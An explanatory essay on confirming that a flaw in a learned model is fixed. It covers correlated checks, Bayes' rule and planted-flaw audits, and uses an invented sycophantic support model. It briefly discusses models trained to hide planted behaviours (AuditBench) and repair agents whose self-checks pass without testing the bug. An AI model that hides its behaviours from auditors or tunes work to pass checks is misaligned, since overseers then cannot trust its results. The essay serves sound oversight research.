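# Confirming that a flaw in a learned model is fixed: independence between diagnosis and verification

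## Finding, fixing and re-checking a flaw in a learned model

A learned model, such as a chatbot, spam filter or image classifier, is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a person wrote. All learned models have flaws, and the people responsible for them deal with those flaws in a loop of diagnosis, repair and verification. Diagnosis is finding the flaw, and the word also covers the tool or test that found it. Repair is any change to the model meant to remove the flaw. Verification is checking whether the repair removed it.

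Engineers very often use the same tool for diagnosis and verification, which is reasonable because the tool has already detected the flaw and is readily available. But the tool probably can't detect anything after the repair that it couldn't detect before, and engineers who try to improve its reading may change the reading more than the model.

Some developers now hand much of the loop to AI agents. *No Second Run* (2026), a report from SII and Xinxu AI on training a language model from scratch, describes agents that detect an anomaly during training, attribute it to a cause, propose a fix and verify it. The fix succeeds if the anomaly disappears. Liu, Jin and colleagues built a similar loop for models that have finished training (*EvalRx*, 2026).

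### A flaw in a program nobody wrote

Most current learned models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic containing adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and a training algorithm adjusts them a little at a time to bring the network's outputs on example data closer to the desired ones. The model in *No Second Run* has about 30 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights, and was trained on 11.8 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its developers chose the data, the algorithm and the size, but not the weights. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to work out what goes on inside networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

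A learned model has no faulty line of code to look up. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) borrows the programmer's definition of a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification, which is what the system is supposed to do. For a learned model, people have little more than that definition to go on. They learn of a flaw through readings, such as the share of test prompts answered wrongly, a score computed from the network's internals, or a count of complaints. A channel is any route by which evidence about the model reaches the person judging it. Every channel has blind spots, which are classes of flaws it cannot detect.

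*No Second Run* describes a real blind spot in monitoring a model that divides its work among many sub-networks. The developers tracked a statistic for how uneven the division was. In one pilot run, layers 15 and 18, out of 48, were badly and persistently unbalanced, but the overall figure looked ordinary, so anyone watching only that figure would have missed the flaw.

### Why programmers re-run the failing test

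Zeller's *Scientific Debugging* describes a toy program that should sort its input but prints 0 and 11 when given 11 and 14. A programmer reproduces the failure, traces the 0 back to the faulty statement, corrects it, and runs the program on the same input again. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the entry-level syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, describes the same sequence. It calls the last step confirmation testing, which should preferably be done by the person who ran the first test. Regression testing can follow, to check whether the fix broke anything else.

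This is sound practice because the programmer can use the code to generalize from one pair of numbers to all the others. One correct answer on 11 and 14 is, by itself, very weak evidence about 3, 9 and 27. Zeller (2003) described how each failure leads back through a chain of causes to a defect, and how a fix has to break that chain. In a program, someone can see where the chain was broken and why the failure won't come back, so the re-run only has to confirm it.

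For a learned model, the re-run has to do that whole job alone, and it can't. Goodfellow and Papernot explained why in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. A tester who finds *n* failing inputs knows that at least *n* exist, but the engineer wants to know that at most *n* exist. They quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Dijkstra was talking about ordinary software, where a programmer can partly make up for this limit by reading the code. Researchers are trying to make networks readable in the same way, but Barez and colleagues do not think it is clear yet that current methods are good enough for the failures that matter most to safety.

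A repair to a learned model can work even when no one knows why. In one case reported by Liu and colleagues, a repair raised a model's accuracy on audio questions from 43.0% to 60.2%, measured on cases that were not used in the search for the repair. Tests did not confirm any of the proposed explanations for the original errors; two were inconclusive and one went against the explanation. Liu and colleagues report the gain and leave the cause open, which seems right, but it means that everything known about this fix comes from measurements.

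None of this makes the re-run optional. *Scientific Debugging* treats a diagnosis as a theory, one that explains the failure and predicts that it will stop after the fix. The re-run tests the prediction, and if the failure is still there, the matter is settled cheaply. In *No Second Run* the imbalance score for layer 15 had passed 14 by the 3-trillion-token mark of the pilot. In the main run, with new settings, it stood at around 5 at the same mark and climbed steeply later on. The fix had eased the anomaly without removing it, and the developers know this because they measured again. (They had changed several settings at once, so they can't say which one helped.)

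Re-running a check after a fix is informative only if the check could have failed. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied AI agents that fix software bugs and check their own fixes. They replayed each passing check on the original, buggy code. Of 2,548 passing checks that allowed a comparison, 46.0% carried no information about the bug. They give the example of a date-formatting routine that mishandles regional formats, with a test that only confirms the output is text and so would pass both before and after the fix. The same precaution takes little effort with a learned model, since it only requires running the check on the unrepaired model first and confirming that it fails.

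### The support model

Suppose a retailer's customer-support model confirms customers' false statements. (The example and all its numbers are invented.) A customer writes, "I have 90 days to return these boots, right?" The limit is 30 days, but the model replies that yes, returns are open for 90 days.

Similar flaws occur in real models, and researchers call them sycophancy. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) showed that models that reject a plainly wrong sum will accept it once the user claims to believe it, and that a small amount of extra training reduces sycophancy. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a prompt in which the user's boss is wrong about the year the Eiffel Tower was completed and the model must agree.

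The retailer's engineers want a detector. As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, which are intermediate results on the way to the answer. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from them. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses about the simplest kind to detect sycophancy:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

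Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The output is the estimated probability that the model is being sycophantic. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its known weaknesses. One weakness, which matters later, is that a successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations but not that the model uses it.

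Reviewers label 600 of the retailer's conversations. The model confirmed a false statement in half of them and corrected one in the other half. The engineers train a probe on 400 and keep the other 200 as held-out data, which they don't use to build the probe, so it cannot score well by memorising them. They use these 200 to measure the probe's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random flawed case a higher score than a random sound one. The probe's AUROC is 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

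They then diagnose the flaw by running the probe over a month of live conversations. It flags 1,200, and reviewers who read a sample agree with most of the flags. To repair the model, the engineers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data, in this case conversations in which the assistant politely corrects the customer. After each round of fine-tuning, they have the model answer the 1,200 conversations afresh and run the probe again. After the fourth round the probe flags nothing, and they close the ticket.

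The model could now be in any of three states:

1. The flaw is gone. The model corrects false statements about returns, and about everything else.
2. The flaw is present but unseen by the probe. The model still confirms false statements, but fine-tuning has changed the activations, and the probe's fixed formula no longer picks the pattern out.
3. The flaw has moved to other situations. The model corrects customers about return periods, which the fine-tuning data covered, and still agrees with them about warranties, or in Spanish, or when they add that someone in the shop told them so.

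Mixtures of these cases are also possible. The probe finds no flaw in any of them, so its result can't show which one occurred. How much that result should raise confidence in the fix depends on the probe's miss rate, the probability that it passes a model that still has the flaw.

There is some evidence that the two bad outcomes can actually happen. For a flaw that stays hidden, *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) reports a synthetic experiment in which a model was repeatedly retrained on the errors that a checker caught. When the checker had a blind spot, the error rate that users would meet fell from 0.33 to 0.25 and then stopped falling. With a perfect checker, it fell to 0. The experiment is too artificial to establish what happens in real language models, but it does show the mechanism working.

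The closest example of a flaw moving to a new place comes from Liu and colleagues. A repair raised a model's accuracy on questions about charts from 49.2% to 79.7%, fixing 45 cases but breaking six that had been right. Those six are new errors, so they don't quite show the old flaw moving, but re-running only the original failures would have missed them.

### Six things the two steps can share

Two checks are independent if, given that the flaw remains, one missing it makes the other no likelier to miss it. People tend to talk about this as a yes-or-no property. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, argue against that for software patches. A test can be hidden from the system that writes the patch and still come from the same misreading of the task, and a single label of "independent" would cover that up. The same goes for learned models. Diagnosis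 and verification can share any of six things, and the retailer's engineers share all of them:

- The definition of the flaw: both steps count only an explicit "yes, that's right", so a reply that silently goes along with the false statement passes.
- The test cases: the same 1,200 conversations serve as the evidence of the flaw and as the evidence of the fix.
- The optimisation target: the engineers kept tuning until the probe's score fell, and that score is also the result they report.
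- The instrument: one probe, reading the same layer with the same formula, before and after.
- The source of labels: one help page determines which statements count as false, and if it is out of date both steps are wrong together.
- The people: one team, with one idea of how customers talk.

Software repair provides some data on the effect of using the same tests to guide a repair and to check it. Wu and colleagues discuss an experiment on 449 programming tasks in which AI models wrote patches and a separate tool generated tests for them. Among patches that passed the generated tests, 21.8% failed withheld tests when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the model and 33.0% failed when it was GPT-4o. After the patches were revised against the generated tests, those shares rose to 25.5% and 35.9%. More patches passed after revision, so the groups being compared differ, and these are old models. The increase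 is still in the expected direction, because passing a test is weaker evidence that a repair works once that test has guided the repair.

How the repair loop is arranged also seems to matter a good deal. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) measured how often patches passed the repair system's own test but failed the reference tests. The rate was 17–26% for SWE-agent, which works in an open-ended way, and 4–5% for Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps.

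Even careful teams don't always fully separate diagnosis from verification. Liu and colleagues reserve a set of cases for the final comparison, so their verification does not reuse the diagnosed cases. But they choose among candidate repairs on the diagnosed cases because they had too few examples of each failure to split the data again. They concede that this may favour repairs tailored to those examples. The syllabus's preference for having the same tester find and re-check a flaw is reasonable where someone can also read the corrected code. The retailer has no code to read, so using one team for both would leave that team's assumptions unchecked.

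The engineers could next run the probe on 1,000 fresh conversations, but that would change only the test cases and leave the other five items on the list as they were. If the probe has stopped working on the fine-tuned model, it will flag just as few of the fresh conversations. The AUROC of 0.95 doesn't show that the probe still works, because it was measured on the model before the repair.

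## How much a passed check proves

After the fourth round of fine-tuning, the retailer's probe flags nothing. The probability that the flaw is gone depends mainly on how often repairs of this kind fail and how often the probe misses a flaw that is still there.

### From a pass to a probability

Suppose that 40% of such repairs leave the flaw in place, and that the check misses 10% of the flaws that remain but raises no false alarms. Out of 1,000 repairs, 400 fail, and 40 of those pass the check anyway. The other 600 work, and all of them pass. A model that passes therefore has a 40 in 640 chance, or 6.25%, of still having the flaw.

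Bayes' rule gives the general form. If $r$ is the probability that the repair failed, judged before anyone runs the check, and $m$ is the miss rate, then

$$P(\text{flaw remains} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{rm}{rm + (1 - r)}$$

A pass cuts the chance that the repair failed from 40% to 6.3%, a large drop for one test. The result depends on the starting figure. If 80% of repairs fail, a pass leaves a 29% chance of failure, and if 10% fail, it leaves 1.1%. Nobody at the retailer knows $r$ precisely, so it makes sense to try several values, starting with the share of past repairs that failed. False alarms matter less here, since a check that wrongly fails one sound model in five would leave 7.7% instead of 6.3%.

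If a second check has the same miss rate and is independent of the first, only 4 of the 400 failed repairs pass both. All 600 good repairs also pass, so about 0.7% of the repairs that pass both checks have failed.

Suppose instead that the engineers have tuned the repair until it passes the check, whether or not the flaw is still there. The miss rate is then 100%. All 1,000 models pass and 400 of them still have the flaw, so the probability that a passing model is flawed is 40%, the same as before the check.

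### The miss rate that counts

The $m$ in Bayes' rule is the probability that the check passes this model if the flaw has survived this repair. The figure that comes with a tool is usually its miss rate on flawed cases collected before the repair. The two match only if surviving flaws are as easy to detect as the original ones, and a repair can easily change how detectable a flaw is.

Suppose nine in ten flawed models have a form of the flaw that the probe always registers, and one in ten has a form that it never registers. The probe's miss rate is then 10%. If a repair fails for reasons unrelated to the probe, perhaps too little fine-tuning data, the failed repairs contain the same mix and the miss rate is still 10%. The retailer's engineers, however, kept fine-tuning until the probe flagged nothing. That removed every form the probe registers, so any remaining flaw must be one it never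 registers, and the miss rate among failed repairs is 100%, even if the probe hasn't changed. If the engineers had run the probe only once, on a finished repair that it hadn't guided, its miss rate would have been much closer to 10%.

The rate at which a probe misses flawed replies also differs from the rate at which it passes flawed models, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the probe misses 10% of sycophantic replies, and the repaired model still gives 20 of them in the 1,200 conversations. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing all 20 would be $0.1^{20}$, and a pass would be as good as proof that the flaw was fixed. But the same model produced all 20 replies and the probe applies the same formula to each, so whatever makes it miss one may well make it miss the rest. Measuring how often the probe passes a flawed model requires running it on many flawed models.

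### Two checks that miss together

The retailer could add a check of a different kind, such as a set of test conversations whose replies reviewers read. If the two checks have miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, the probability that both pass a model that still has the flaw is

$$m_{12} = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two checks' misses, computed only over models that still have the flaw. It is 0 for independent checks and positive when each tends to miss what the other misses. With both miss rates at 10% and $\rho$ at 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Using 5.5% in place of $m$, Bayes' rule gives a 3.5% chance that the flaw remains, about five times the chance with independent checks.

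| Evidence | Chance that a flawed model passes | Chance that the flaw remains |
|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 40% |
| One check | 10% | 6.3% |
| Two checks, $\rho$ = 0.5 | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Two independent checks | 1% | 0.7% |
| A check the engineers tuned the repair to pass | 100% | 40% |

Doctors face the same problem when they order one test after another. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) points out that studies have often evaluated each test only in isolation, and that the simplest way to combine the results is then to assume independence, which is a strong assumption. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the follow-up test is less sensitive among the people whom the earlier test cleared. In the retailer's case, the reviewers' check is there only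 to catch flawed models that the probe has already passed, and it misses 55% of those, compared with 10% of flawed models overall.

Fanshawe and colleagues also note that the tests' error rates limit how strongly their errors can be correlated. If both checks miss 10% of flawed models, $\rho$ can range from about −0.11, where no flawed model passes both, to 1, where the second check adds nothing. If one check misses 10% and the other 30%, the maximum is about 0.51. A $\rho$ of 0.5 is therefore moderate for the first pair but nearly the worst possible for the second, so a value from one pair shouldn't be applied to another.

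### Why separately built checks miss the same flaws

Even if two teams build their checks without talking to each other, $\rho$ need not be near zero, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They were working at NASA on a method in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The hope was that the programs would fail independently, as worn-out hardware parts more or less do.

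For any input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of all the programmers who might have got the job whose programs would fail on $x$. Pick two of them at random, separately. The chance that both programs fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the value if the two programs failed independently. The variance is the excess over that value, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. If one program fails, the input was probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too, even if neither was copied from the other.

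The argument carries over to checks if $x$ is a flaw and $\theta(x)$ is the proportion of possible checks that would miss it. Suppose 90% of flaws are easy and are missed by only 5% of checks, while the other 10% are hard and are missed by 55%. The average miss rate is still 10%. But the chance that two checks picked separately both miss a flaw is 3.25% instead of 1%, and hard flaws account for nearly all of those joint misses. After two passes, the retailer has a 2.1% chance of a surviving flaw instead of 0.7%.

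### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of whether real programs behave this way, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The programs used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared every output with that of a trusted reference program.

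Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict only about 127 joint failures, so these were roughly ten times as common as expected. A standard statistical test overwhelmingly rejected independence.

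Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at the chosen point is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 cases where the second did. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching at one place can't explain them. They didn't think the specification was to blame either, because they had rewritten it to address ambiguities found in an earlier experiment.

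The result started a long argument. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to invent the voting method, and several of his former students objected that the student programmers had followed a casual process, that the testing was inadequate, and that the problem was too small to allow for diversity. They also said that their own experiments had given different results. In one of these, six programs had 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, so this account comes from one side of the dispute. Their best point is that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because programs can fail on the same input through quite different faults, as some of theirs had. They also say that the UCLA group had not tested for independence at all, and that a later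 NASA-led study supported their conclusion. That study covered 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part in it.

They concluded only that independence did not hold for this problem, and they seem clearly right about that. They did not claim that redundancy was useless, and whether it is worth the money is a separate dispute. Popov and Strigini, in *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, describe opponents who would rather spend the money on engineering one version well, and supporters who find the benefit of diversity obvious.

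AI has made the experiment easy to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents and got 48 programs that passed the entry test. On a million inputs there were 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting still cut failures about threefold, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. If failures had been independent, the average for groups of three would have been below one. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which fits poorly with the earlier view that the specification was sound.

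Using different AI models helps only partly. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied programs that twelve models had written for 224 problems. When the programs came from different models, votes among three or five of them achieved a little over two-fifths of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When one model had written them all, the votes achieved less than a third. A second check written by an AI model is likely to have similar limits, and AI models acting as judges also share errors.

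### Measuring overlap with planted flaws

All of this concerns programs, and the retailer has checks. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to methods of finding faults. Using one method twice always does worse than independence would suggest, except in the unreal case where every fault is equally hard to find. With two different methods, A and B, the variance gives way to a covariance:

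$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

A covariance can be negative. If the faults that are hard for A are easy for B, the pair does *better* than independence.

They tested this on data from an experiment in which students looked for faults in two simulated railway-signalling programs. The experimenters had put eight faults into each program, based on faults seen in the industry. Some students read the code and others ran tests. One fault was missed by 15% of the code readers and 94% of the testers, and another by 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. In one program, reading plus testing would leave 17.9% of the faults undiscovered, compared with 21.7% if the two methods missed faults independently and 25.3% for two rounds of reading. In the other program the corresponding figures were 19.9%, 19.4% and 23.5%, so the two methods missed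 the same faults slightly more often than independence would predict. In both programs, combining two kinds of check would leave fewer faults than repeating the same kind, though sixteen faults and a few dozen students are limited evidence.

The experiment was possible because the researchers knew where the faults were. The equivalent for learned models is to plant flaws. The retailer's engineers would train many copies of the support model to confirm false statements, varying the topics, the languages and the training method. They would put each copy through the same repair as the real model, including any tuning against the probe, and keep the copies in which the flaw survived. They can tell which those are because they know exactly what they planted and can test for it directly. Then they would run both checks on every survivor. (They should run them on some sound models as well, to count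 false alarms.)

Suppose 200 flawed copies survive the repair, with these invented results:

| | Reviewers' check finds the flaw | Reviewers' check misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the flaw | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Probe misses it | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Each check misses 20 models, or 10%. If the checks were independent, they would both miss about 2 of the same models. They both miss 11, or 5.5%, and solving the joint-miss formula for $\rho$ gives 0.5. The engineers can skip $\rho$ and put the 5.5% straight into Bayes' rule.

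Joint misses are rare, so a small set of planted models can easily contain none. With 20 models and a true joint miss rate of 5.5%, there would be no joint misses about a third of the time, and the checks would look perfectly complementary. To be 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below 1%, the engineers would need about 300 flawed models with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli took this point further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

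### Which tools miss which planted flaws

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) may be the largest public set of this kind. It has 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, which is roughly the retailer's flaw. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit to it, using a weaker and a stronger method. An AI agent questioned each model, with ordinary chat alone or with chat plus one extra tool, and made ten guesses at the behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

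With chat alone the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which has a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. These averages conceal large differences between behaviours:

| Planted behaviour | Chat alone | Chat plus a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64, with summaries of automated test conversations |
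| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64, with the same summaries |
| Argues against AI regulation (document-trained, weaker concealment) | 1 of 16 | 8 of 16, with a tool that splits activations into readable features |

The conversation summaries averaged 30.9%, slightly worse than chat alone, but were much better at finding the retailer's kind of flaw. Someone choosing tools by their overall score would have dropped them. Every tool that reads the model's internals failed to find another behaviour, which was giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company. Once the agent could make the model write the user's side of conversations, it found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the invented users kept mentioning where they worked.

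It is encouraging that the tools miss different flaws, but *AuditBench* also contains flaws that were hard for all of them to find. On models trained from documents with the weaker concealment training, the average success rate across tools was 51.3%. On models trained from example conversations with the stronger concealment training, it was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. This looks very much like Eckhardt and Lee's varying difficulty, with the way a flaw was trained into the model determining how hard it was for all the tools to find.

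These success rates can't be used to calculate $\rho$, because every configuration used the same agent with the same chat access, so they aren't separate checks. Some of the misses came from the agent, not the tool. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the feature-reading tool brought up features about programming problems and their test inputs, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Any two tools used by that agent would share this weakness, much as two tools used by one retail team would.

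The miss rates are also probably higher than they would be for verification. The agent had to work out what was wrong, whereas someone verifying a repair already knows what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues found that coming up with the right hypothesis was the hard part.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A miss rate measured on planted flaws is useful only if natural flaws are about as hard to detect, and they may be harder or easier. Planting a flaw usually means briefly training the model on one narrow thing. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small and readable part of the model's internals, so their models may be easier to audit than ones in which a flaw emerged gradually from ordinary training. But Sheshadri and colleagues also trained their models to hide the planted behaviour. The retailer's model has had no such training, so its flaw may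 well be easier to find.

Planting can also add flaws that nobody intended. In the first version of *AuditBench*, many of the models with the stronger concealment training would finish a reply and then write a message from the user, because on average 11.2% of the training pairs mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of such replies fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the researchers read the remaining few and found only false positives. A check calibrated on models with planted flaws might respond to a side effect like this instead of the planted flaw, and so look better than it is.

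The signalling experiment suggests a partial remedy, which is to copy flaws that people have met in practice. The retailer could plant false statements taken from its own complaint records. It could also plant the same flaw by several training methods and use the highest miss rate instead of the average, since nobody knows which method most resembles how the real flaw arose. Even so, if the planted flaws were all easy to plant and the natural one is subtle, the true miss rate could be much higher than any measured rate.

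### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Sometimes no flaws have been planted, and the only data are the lists of flaws that two tools found. Ecologists have long used similar data to estimate animal populations, through a method called capture-recapture. Software engineers have borrowed the method to decide whether a document needs another inspection.

Suppose tool A finds 40 distinct situations in which the support model confirms false statements, tool B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. B found 24 of A's 40, or 60%. If B is equally good at finding the situations that A missed, then its 30 are 60% of the total, and the total is

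$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A n_B}{n_{AB}} = \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50$$

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 situations, so 4 remain unseen. These 4 affect the repair as well as the check, because the engineers can only write fine-tuning data for situations they know about.

The estimate rests on a weak assumption, that B does as well on what A missed as on what A found. Suppose there are another 20 situations that neither tool can register, perhaps because both tools work only in English and these customers write in Spanish. The counts are still 40, 30 and 24, and the estimate is still 50, but the true total is 70, with 24 unseen instead of 4. The error is smaller, but in the same direction, when some flaws are easy for both tools and others are hard for both. The lists then share more entries than independence would produce, and since the shared count is the denominator, the estimate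 comes out too low. If the tools specialise in different flaws, the estimate comes out too high.

*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared several such models with data from real inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. *Evaluation of capture recapture models*, which used naturally occurring defects in requirements documents, found that estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. Two tools therefore provide weak support for the calculation, and if they work in similar ways, the 4 is better read as a minimum.

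The worst case is using the same tool twice. If the probe lists 40 situations and a second run lists the same 40, the formula gives an estimated total of 40 × 40 / 40 = 40, with none unseen, no matter how many the probe can't detect.

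## Separating the flaw from the test that revealed it

The retailer's engineers opened their ticket with "probe flags 1,200 conversations". By that wording, any change that brings the count to zero is a repair, even one that scrambles the activations and leaves the replies unchanged. So before repairing anything, the engineers should state the flaw as a claim about the model that would still make sense if the probe didn't exist.

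For the support model, the claim might be that when a customer states something false about the retailer's policies, the model confirms it or carries on as if it were true. The claim covers warranties and discounts as well as returns. It also covers cases where the model doesn't reply "yes" but sends a return label for boots bought 60 days ago.

The engineers then list what else should hold if the flaw is really gone:

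| If the flaw is gone | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The model corrects false statements about warranties, delivery and discounts | Topics that the fine-tuning data left out |
| It corrects them in Spanish, and when the customer quotes a shop assistant | New wordings and languages |
| It doesn't act on a false statement later in the conversation | Whole conversations, read by reviewers |
| It still agrees with customers who are right | The same questions with the true figure, 30 days |
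| Fewer customers turn up with boots they can no longer return | Complaint records |

Any of these could fail even when the probe flags nothing. The fourth is easy to forget, but without it a model that contradicted everyone would look like a success.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose a similar document for software written by AI agents, which they call a Verification Contract. For each requirement, it lists claims that a test could prove false and the evidence each claim needs. A person approves it before any code exists, so the builder can't shape the claims afterwards. It also records open questions, which for the retailer would include whether the help page or the policy team is the authority on what counts as false. The contract is a sensible idea, but Sion and April's experiment didn't test it, because the verifiers were given the specification instead.

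### Gender bias in word embeddings

The best-known repair that failed for lack of such a claim was made to word embeddings, an older technology than today's language models. An embedding gives each word a list of numbers, learned from text, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. Embeddings also learn stereotypes from that text. One embedding completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

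In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues defined the gender bias of a word $w$ as its projection on a "gender direction", the difference between the lists for "he" and "she":

$$\text{bias}(w) = \vec{w} \cdot (\vec{he} - \vec{she})$$

Their repair set the gender projection to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother". In 2018 Zhao and colleagues instead trained an embedding that gathered gender information into one coordinate, which users could drop. Both groups reported much less bias by the same definition.

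Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for the bias elsewhere. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words from before the repair and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. They then counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours were male-biased and compared that with the word's original bias.

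| Test | 2016 method, before and after | 2018 method, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9%, 92.5% | 100%, 85.6% |
| New classifier's accuracy | 98.3%, 88.9% | 98.7%, 96.5% |
| Correlation of neighbours with original bias | 0.741, 0.686 | 0.773, 0.736 |

The repairs hardly changed the distances between ordinary words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's bias but does not determine it.

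Their tests also have limits. They used the most biased words, where any remaining bias is easiest to find, and they took each word's gender label from the original projection. They didn't test a real system such as a CV screener, though they argued that one would have many opportunities to pick up the remaining bias. Even with these limits, the tests contradict the claim that the bias was gone. Checking a list like the retailer's, with "stereotyped words no longer cluster together" on it, would have exposed the problem before publication.

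### Removing a concept from every direction

Later methods try to remove a concept more thoroughly. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that changes the representations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier (one that works from a weighted sum, like the retailer's probe) from recovering the concept. The formula makes the two groups' averages identical, but a curved boundary can still separate groups with the same average. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) illustrates this with a toy example of four points.

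A probe with a curved boundary can recover a surprising amount of information that a linear probe misses. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four image models' representations of celebrity faces, over 85 pairs of attributes. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance level, but LEACE's formula guarantees that result. On new faces, linear probes reached 0.538 to 0.554, while small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903.

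He and colleagues also describe a case in which representations passed two audits but still leaked information. Suppose a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can diagnose a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube. After LEACE, the linear probe again scored 0.5. The second audit tested whether the representations reveal more about the tube than the diagnosis does. Most patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, so the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of 0.886. An attacker using only the representations reached 0.804, so they passed this audit too. But when the researchers compared patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube, with an AUROC of 0.771. Both audits had pooled all patients, so neither could detect a leak among patients with the same diagnosis.

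Adversarial removal, which trains the model against a classifier, is also often incomplete. But complete removal may be possible. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports settings in which classifiers' accuracy fell to near chance. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that their method would defeat any classifier under ideal conditions, though they say that real training may not reach those conditions. Even successful removal shows only that the concept can't be recovered. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which studies image classifiers that keep using a visual cue after its removal, warns against treating successful linear erasure as proof that the model's decisions no longer rely on the concept.

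### Explanations that find a flaw and confirm its cure

Engineers who debug image classifiers often use saliency maps, heat maps that show which parts of an image mattered most to the output. A map might show that a bird classifier relies on blue sky. The engineers add pictures of birds against other backgrounds, retrain, and make a new map, which highlights the bird. They have used the same method to diagnose the flaw and to verify the fix, so anything the method can't detect would be missed both times.

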